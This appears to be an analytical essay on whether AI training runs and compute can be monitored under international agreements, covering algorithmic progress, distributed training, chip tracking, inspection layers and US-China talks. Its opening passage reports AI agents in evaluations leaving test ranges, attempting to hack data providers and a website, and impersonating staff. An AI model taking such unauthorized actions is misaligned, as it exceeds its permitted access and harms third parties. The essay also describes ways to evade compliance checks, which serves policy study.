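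Researchers have found some AI agent activity after the fact. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a web security service and found signs of AI agents at work since at least March 6. The agents had tried to hack three providers of public data. The researchers linked two of the attempts to OpenAI by comparing them with activity the company had already acknowledged. But the agents appeared to be looking up ordinary statistics, and had turned to hacking when simpler methods failed. An attempted break-in by an AI model therefore doesn't show that anyone was testing its ability to hack.

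How often an evaluation leaves traces outside the test environment depends heavily on the setup. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, which deliberately allowed internet access, about one run in 12 involved unauthorized actions, though most of these were not break-ins. Rowe and colleagues expected cyber testers to leave their closed ranges because they needed realism, and AISI's reason for allowing internet access fits that argument.

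Such cases continued in October, when agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. But testers now have strong reasons to prevent such cases. AISI is restricting internet access on its ranges and introducing live monitoring, and Anthropic has set new requirements for outside partners. A state that wanted to keep its evaluations secret could disconnect the range from the internet.

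## How long large training runs will stay detectable

How long AI training runs stay detectable depends on which runs a government wants to detect. It may want to know when a rival is training the most powerful model yet, or when anyone is training a model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Training the most powerful model usually takes one of the largest runs of its time, and the largest runs are growing, while the run needed to reach any fixed level of ability is shrinking. The largest runs could therefore stay detectable for many years after outsiders can no longer detect the runs that produce a particular dangerous ability.

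Nuclear monitoring has no equivalent problem. A 1-kiloton explosion in contact with hard rock shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1960, and the instruments have improved.

### The largest runs and the dangerous ones

The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip efficiency has improved more slowly, so data centers have kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. Satellites will easily find a site of that size, but they still won't show what its chips are computing.

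The size of a training run is also a fairly good guide to how well the model performs. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance, but it explained less among weaker models. A country that wants the best model therefore still needs a large training run, though it may not need one to match an older model.

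Even at the frontier, training runs do not always grow. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training. Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by the size of its runs that year would have wrongly concluded that it was slowing down.

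### How fast a given ability becomes cheaper to train

Algorithmic progress is the reduction in the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two.

Recent estimates of the rate vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a factor of about 1.6 a year with training data and model size held fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but half the weight is on the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

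The highest estimates cover the most sources of improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. This covers all training, including the later stages. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of ability, drew a line through those that had reached it with the least computing so far. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave 60. MIRI expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

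Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's figure leaves out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent gains. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute.

The broader estimates are more relevant to detection, because a developer trying to match a known ability will use every saving available, including other people's models. They are also the least certain. Readers in a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's estimate objected that a few inefficient large models had inflated it. The reply was that efficiency still rose by factors of 16 to 26 a year at levels of ability those models didn't affect. Epoch AI questioned its own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years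 apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, which seems too much for two fairly similar designs.

Savings may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for much larger runs, estimates based on frontier runs overstate how much a small secret run would gain. An agreement that stopped runs from growing would then also slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the runs a treaty would cover.

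### A rough calculation of the time left

Chips also do more computing with the same power each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems became 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year between 2019 and 2025, counting the power their buildings use. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes about 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year.

These two rates give a simple estimate of how long a run that reaches a fixed ability will need a site large enough for satellites to find:

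Years left = ln(P / 10) / ln(a × e)

P is the power in megawatts that the run needs today, and 10 MW is roughly the level below which satellite searches begin to fail. The computing needed falls by a factor of a each year, and energy efficiency rises by a factor of e. The power needed therefore falls by a factor of a × e each year, and the formula gives the time until it reaches 10 MW.

For example, if a is 3 and e is 1.6, the power needed falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. A run that needs 100 MW today would reach the limit in 1.5 years, and one that needs 1,000 MW would reach it in 2.9 years. But 1.6 is higher than both measured rates for energy efficiency, and 3 is well below Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress. The next table sets e to 1.4 and varies a. The 42 MW column shows the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example.

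| Yearly fall in computing needed (a) | Years left from 42 MW | From 100 MW | From 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 times | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 times | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Epoch AI's factor of 10 suits the formula best, because it covers all the training compute needed to reach the same ability. For an ability that only a 1,000 MW site can produce today, the two ends of the factor's 80 percent interval give 1.1 and 4.5 years until a site too small to find could produce it. That might happen before 2030.

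With a factor of 10, a run that initially needs ten times as much power stays visible for only about ten months longer. Analysts would also gain about ten months if they learned to find 1 MW sites as reliably as they now find 10 MW sites. Slowing algorithmic progress would help more.

A strict agreement might keep large training runs detectable for longer. In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes that under such an agreement software would improve by 50 percent a year and hardware by 6 percent. With those rates in the formula, a 100 MW run would stay visible for 5 years and a 1,000 MW run for almost 10.

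But slower progress also makes longer runs worthwhile, which the formula does not account for. A developer whose run takes too long will be overtaken by someone who starts later with better chips and methods and more money. Rahman calculates that the longest sensible run is now about 4.5 months but would be 740 days under the agreement. A run that needs 100 MW for 90 days needs only about 12 MW if it can take 740. At the slower rates of progress, this run would drop below the limit after five months instead of five years, while the 1,000 MW run would still take more than five years to do so.

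The formula also assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, though AI now does part of the research that drives it. Tadepalli modeled whether this could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no growth in computing or staff, and it did in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability because the inputs are too uncertain. Any acceleration would shorten the times in the table.

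The research behind a large training run could make a secret program easier to detect. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. A program that had to invent its own methods might need more chips for experiments than for the final run. But it could spread the experiments over several sites, and a program that copied published methods would need fewer experiments.

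### Spreading a run over many sites

The formula assumes that the whole run takes place at one site. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Distributed training reduces how much they have to exchange. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result.

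In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) found that synchronizing two machines only every 500 steps cut the traffic between them from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

Rahman simulated much larger networks of this kind. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman examined what a developer could train using only clusters too small to require registration, assuming ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, ample funding, as much training data as needed, and a run of up to 740 days.

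The simulation first works out how much computing the chips perform, and then reduces it by a factor η for the losses from spreading them out:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The four parts account for losses from copies drifting apart between exchanges, compressing the messages, averaging many different copies, and the further compression needed when several sites share one copy. The loss from drift is small. For a model with 250 billion parameters that synchronizes every 50 steps, η_H is 1 − 0.05 × log10(50), or about 0.91. Averaging usually causes the largest loss, and in the largest networks without shared copies it leaves less than a fifth of the computing.

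These are the cheapest networks that the simulation found:

| Computing after losses (FLOP) | Clusters | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run at one site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column is lower for the larger runs because small clusters have too little memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a small model for much longer than is efficient. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the cost by more than 120, but the result is only as good as a single-site run about three times as large.

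Breaking the proposed ban would be cheap near its limit of 10^24 FLOP but very expensive at the scale of today's largest runs. Each cluster of 16 chips would draw about 21 kilowatts, so no satellite could distinguish it from the ordinary equipment of a small business.

A developer hiding only from satellites could do the run at one site. At the speeds assumed earlier, with 8-bit arithmetic, about 2,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 740 days on less than 3 MW. Splitting the run across thousands of tiny clusters makes sense only if inspectors can find anything larger.

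For bigger runs, a developer could use a few sites just below 10 MW each. Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly when the sites can be larger, and cites an earlier study that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centers for one training run. Splitting a run evenly over ten sites reduces the power at each site almost tenfold. At Epoch AI's rate of progress, that would end detection up to ten months sooner.

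The evidence for the simulation is strongest for small runs. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the proposed limit. Rahman based the main loss factors on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. The finding that distributed training can exceed the proposed limits looks solid, since a run about twice the size of Covenant-72B would do so, but the figures for 10^26 FLOP are much less certain.

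Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them could stay below the limit on computing power while holding a much larger model. MIRI would therefore also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI said in April that with this rule, a secret training run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many clusters. Rahman's paper, published in May, gives the same increase in clusters but puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

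The additional clusters matter more than the money because someone has to install and maintain equipment at every location, and any of those people might report it. But the new limit would not affect every run. The cheapest networks in the simulation for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already consist of 16-H100 clusters, which have exactly the permitted memory. MIRI's claim that the limit makes secret runs much costlier and easier to catch is therefore best supported for runs between those two sizes.

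Spreading out a run also creates internet traffic between the sites, but Rahman doubts that monitoring it would help. Each site would need less than 40 megabits per second, which an average American home connection can handle, and the traffic would be encrypted.

### More ability without another large run

A finished model can become more capable without new training. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and many do better if they can take more steps. On some benchmarks, the switch to such models was as big an improvement as the Transformer, according to a study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Daley points out that a government watching only for training runs would miss abilities added this way.

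Running a model for longer also takes chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, suggests that if a dangerous ability required enough inference, only large, visible clusters could supply it. That is possible, but inference is much easier to spread out than training, because chips working on separate requests need not exchange results. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's small test, training sent about 100,000 times as much data between machines as inference did. A developer could therefore divide inference among many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

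Inference is also becoming cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of computing now supports more agent work. An ability that needs a large cluster at first may soon need only a small one.

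A developer can also train an existing model further. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban such additional training above 10^23 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of that size takes 32 H100s and 42 kilowatts for 90 days, so outsiders could not see it from above. Whether it produced a dangerous ability would depend mostly on the model the developer started with.

Anyone who copies a finished model can skip the training run. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model's owner may be unable to prove to other governments that every copy is gone.

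Many copies are legal because some developers publish their models' weights. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of abilities. If developers keep that pace, anyone could download a model with a given ability about four months after the ability first appears, and a thief could have one sooner. Four months is shorter than almost every estimate in the table. Governments that can see large runs still get some warning of what may soon spread, but they can't tell from the runs who will end up with the model.

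### More places to hide

The number of ordinary data centers is also growing. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips manufacturers sell each quarter is doubling every nine months. Analysts have to identify every new site above 10 MW and, if they can, rule it out. Seismologists found mining blasts less of a problem than they had feared, but ordinary data centers may not become any easier to rule out.

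Growth also increases the number of chips that could go missing. If the total doubled and the untraced share stayed the same, the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for would become roughly two million. Barnett similarly argues that even if governments can find most of the world's chips, the remainder may be enough for a large run.

Unusual locations are a smaller concern for now. An underwater data center would release its heat into the sea, so satellite images would show no cooling towers, but it would still need a power supply and ships to install it. Data centers in orbit would be hard to hide because other countries can track launches and satellites. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) forecasts that they will provide little of the world's computing before 2030. Slow links between satellites would probably restrict orbital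 data centers to inference at first.

### Estimates of how long detection will last

Few authors have given a figure for how long detection will last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical detectability of frontier runs "could erode within a decade" if distributed training keeps improving. A decade seems reasonable for the largest runs, and is possibly too pessimistic, since the sites are still growing and the simulated cost of spreading a run thinly rises steeply with its size. For a run that reaches a fixed level of ability, a decade is probably too long. Such a run would stay visible that long only if software and hardware both improved very slowly and the developer were in a hurry.

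Daley takes a middle position, arguing that large runs are visible now and worth monitoring in the near term, but that training compute is not "a permanent proxy" for what AI can do. Daley also expects governments to argue about when better training methods have made an agreed limit obsolete. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely enough to fuel such disputes. An agreement that kept its limit at 10^26 FLOP for five years could end up permitting the models it was meant to prevent.

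Barnett is more worried that governments will act too late. Governments could, with difficulty, reverse some of the changes that make monitoring harder, for example by gathering scattered chips into fewer sites. But Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. The point at which control becomes impossible may be clear only afterwards, so Barnett wants governments to prepare while large runs still need large sites.

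Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of an agreement would fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, though they did not estimate when. They compared three tasks: watching the chips in known data centers, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding undeclared sites. They concluded that finding hidden sites would fail first, because small sites look too ordinary. The other two tasks would become more expensive but remain possible, since they involve chips that someone already knows about. If governments could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites mainly when an agreement began, and starting the agreement sooner would make that search easier.

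## What monitoring by agreement could add

An agreement on AI could let inspectors count chips, check records and install meters, and so learn much that satellites cannot show. Unlike seismic waves from a nuclear test, this evidence would no longer be available if the monitored country stopped cooperating.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that the rules may have to cover. Its conclusion therefore doesn't depend on training runs staying large and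 visible, but it does require states to install special monitoring hardware in data centers and build a shared data center that both sides trust.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into three smaller questions: whether the work a data center declares is described accurately, whether the data center did anything else, and whether anyone has a hidden data center.

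### Tracking chips from the factory

As training runs shrink, the search for hidden data centers is likely to fail first. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips, which they expect to be more reliable, though they would still look for secret sites. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A secret site, however, can look ordinary, and distributed training lets many small sites work as one.

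Tracking would begin with each country declaring its AI chips and inspectors visiting the data centers to count them. Inspectors would also record new chips at the factory and follow them to a declared site. Security cameras could then show whether any chips left these sites.

Timed messages could also help inspectors verify where chips are without entering the building. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. But anyone who extracted the key could use it in another device to make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought these checks would probably need chips that are harder to tamper with.

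Inspectors could count chips and install cameras with existing technology, and American export controls already define which chips count as AI chips, but governments have no agreement that lets inspectors in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their draft would allow clusters larger than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities.

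The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so a developer could do a somewhat larger run without approval on an unmonitored cluster. Chip tracking would also miss chips that disappeared before the inventory, such as the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, and knowing where the other chips are would not show what they compute.

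### Recording the work and re-running samples

To show what a data center's chips compute, its operator could keep a register of every job, listing the code, data, model and number of chip-hours. During a training run, the operator would also save copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random. For each one, a trusted machine would load the copy saved at the start, repeat the declared computation and compare the result with the next copy.

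The number of samples inspectors need depends on how much of the register is false. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. Colossus 2, which has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, provides about 2.4 billion H100-hours in 90 days, so the run would use only 3 percent of them. Suppose the operator disguised this run as permitted work, every entry covered the same number of chip-hours, and re-running a false entry always exposed it. If q is the false share and n the number of random checks, then:

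Chance of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 3 percent of the register's entries are false, 100 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would fill 0.03 percent of the register, so inspectors would need about 10,000 checks for the same chance.

But re-running a computation does not always expose a false entry. AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a computation, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences. A cheater could also design code and data to pass the check. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved research problem.

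Both sides also have to trust the machine that does the re-running. The operator will worry that it leaks the model, and the inspectors will worry that the operator has rigged it. Harack and colleagues would solve this with their shared data center, which could run checks without revealing the underlying data. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and in 2025 Baker and colleagues listed small trusted clusters among the things that still had to be built.

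Sampling the register also cannot uncover work that the operator left out. Inspectors would have to compare the total declared chip-hours with the total the data center could have supplied. Ruling out an unrecorded run of 10^26 FLOP at Colossus 2 would require its operator to account for more than 97 percent of its chip-hours. Idle and broken chips could easily make up more than the remaining 3 percent, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that those chips were really unused.

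### Measuring power and network traffic

Power meters could provide a total that does not come from the operator's records. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computing the data center had done, then compare the estimate with the register. They would first need to know how much power each declared job should use and how efficiently it should run, which is another unsolved problem on Baker and colleagues' list. At Colossus 2, a 3 percent error in the estimate would be enough to hide the run in the example.

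Power readings can also help tell training from inference. In simulations, the method Kimpson and colleagues tested caught nearly all training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Scher and Thiergart expected such methods to work poorly against a state that disguised its training. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record what each kind of work looks like at that site.

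Network taps, which copy traffic without interrupting it, could reveal more. In an optical cable, a tap diverts a little of the light to a recorder. For each message, the recorder stores the time, the address information and a digital fingerprint of the contents, while the operator keeps the contents themselves. If inspectors later question a message, the operator has to produce contents that match the fingerprint and fit the declared job.

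According to nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note updated in April 2026, taps on the cables leaving a data center would cost less than 0.01 percent of its price. Taps on the much heavier traffic between chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, even if they recorded only random samples. For a $10 billion data center, that is less than $1 million for the outside cables and $20 million to $150 million for the inside ones.

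Much of the hardware already exists. Manufacturers sell optical splitters in large numbers, and automated stock trading networks use fast programmable taps. But many of the shortest links between AI chips are copper, which an optical splitter cannot tap, so switch or cable-component makers would have to change their products. An operator might also hide information in the timing of permitted messages. The note calls for a first demonstration at a data center that only does inference.

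Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting traffic as well as recording it. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not exchange training results efficiently with other groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Distributed training makes the limit harder to set. In Rahman's simulation, each small cluster needed less than 40 megabits per second to take part in a distributed run, so the limit would have to be very low.

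### Six layers and how independent they are

Baker and colleagues combine technical checks with information from people. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme.

| Layer | What it could contribute | State of development in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | Some versions common, secure ones still to be developed | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
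| Network taps | A comparison of traffic with declared work | Proposal, could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that declared work adds up | Proposal, could be added to existing chips | Someone may design work to pass the checks |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports of violations by staff | Ready to use | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
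| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Ready to use | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted signals | In use | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they were all independent, a violator would escape all six less than 2 percent of the time. But network taps and power meters would both rely on trusted clusters to analyze the data, and the last three layers all work better when many people know about the violation. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three human ones, a violator would escape 25 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", so the real figure should lie between the two.

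The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Harack and colleagues would extend monitoring to small data centers, but that could mean checking tens of thousands of sites. Qualified inspectors would be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

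### Access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

Even if the technology worked, governments might refuse to let inspectors use it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such reluctance explains why arms control is rare. As Daley summarizes their argument, the access that shows a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when monitoring from outside is not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and banned work happen side by side.

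To check that an AI training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a data center has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading company trains its models. By comparison, the seismic waves from a nuclear test reveal little about the bomb beyond the size and location of the explosion.

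Daley argues that better monitoring can make this problem worse. Better analysis lets inspectors detect more violations, but it also lets them learn more secrets from the same data. For example, a series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images and job advertisements. Inspectors could also store the data and analyze it years later with better tools. A government that expects this will offer less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side will ask for more access. Opponents of the agreement in either country can cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter proof.

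This argument is strongest for raw data such as power readings, because better software can keep extracting new information from them. It applies less to a check that gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer, and Daley accepts that cryptographic methods can limit what such a check reveals. Governments have accepted risky access before, as in 1988, when American and Soviet specialists measured each other's nuclear explosions.

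Daley proposes "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn. The monitored country should also be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Network taps show how this might work. They record fingerprints of messages rather than their contents, and the operator can attach its own splitter to see every bit the tap sends to the inspectors. But the log still contains the time of each message, so it could reveal the rhythm of experiments that worries Daley.

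Nobody has shown that filterability would work against a determined state, and Daley calls it conjecture. As evidence, he cites a method that reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Filtering also does not limit what spies learn elsewhere, and it cannot settle how much doubt a government should accept. Daley therefore expects it only to slow the cycle of doubt and demands for access.

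Daley also wants both sides to test evasion methods together, with independent replication, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical objection whenever an agreement is close. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work for the test ban, which is far too long for AI. He suggests short trials that the participants revise as the technology changes.

His own test case is a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting their size. Each would get warning of the other's runs and could keep developing AI. But a government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival even this warning.

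### Why cyber testing has no equivalent route

The measures for AI all depend on specialized chips, which are scarce enough to count. Cyber weapons need only ordinary computers, so inspectors could not total the computing power available for testing them.

Inspection would also harm the owner of a cyber weapon more than the owner of an AI model. A cyber weapon that exploits an unknown flaw may stop working once the inspectors' government learns of the flaw and repairs it, whereas an AI model works just as well after inspectors have confirmed how much computing went into it.

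Rowe and colleagues' scheme for inspecting computers suits a country that has given up its cyber weapons and so has no working weapon to protect. But a country that kept its weapons and promised only not to test them could store and test them in the areas closed to inspectors. Digital fingerprints would not help much, because they can show that two files are identical but not whether an unfamiliar file is a weapon.

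AI differs from cyber weapons only in degree. An inspector who copied an AI model could do great harm, since the copy would have all of the model's abilities. Chip tracking will also become less useful for monitoring as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. It would already do little to reveal tests of AI as a hacking tool, because such tests need so little computing.

### The talks between the United States and China

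The United States and China held talks on AI throughout 2026. At the time of the Beijing summit in May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two countries planned a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports.

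President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, but both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree* (2026).

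In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes this agenda, which does not include verification. The September statements on AI do not mention verification either.

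After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rated rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expected only limited verification even after five years of work.

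Rules on data centers would be easier to verify, but the two governments disagree more about them. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American restrictions on AI chips. Chip tracking would require the two countries to cooperate on chips that the United States is trying to keep from China.

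Researchers have gone further than the diplomats in considering how the United States and China might verify AI commitments. On November 24, a group of Chinese and Western specialists published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which argues that verification could make more kinds of cooperation possible. The planned exchange on testing methods might give officials a place to begin the joint technical trials that Daley recommends. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
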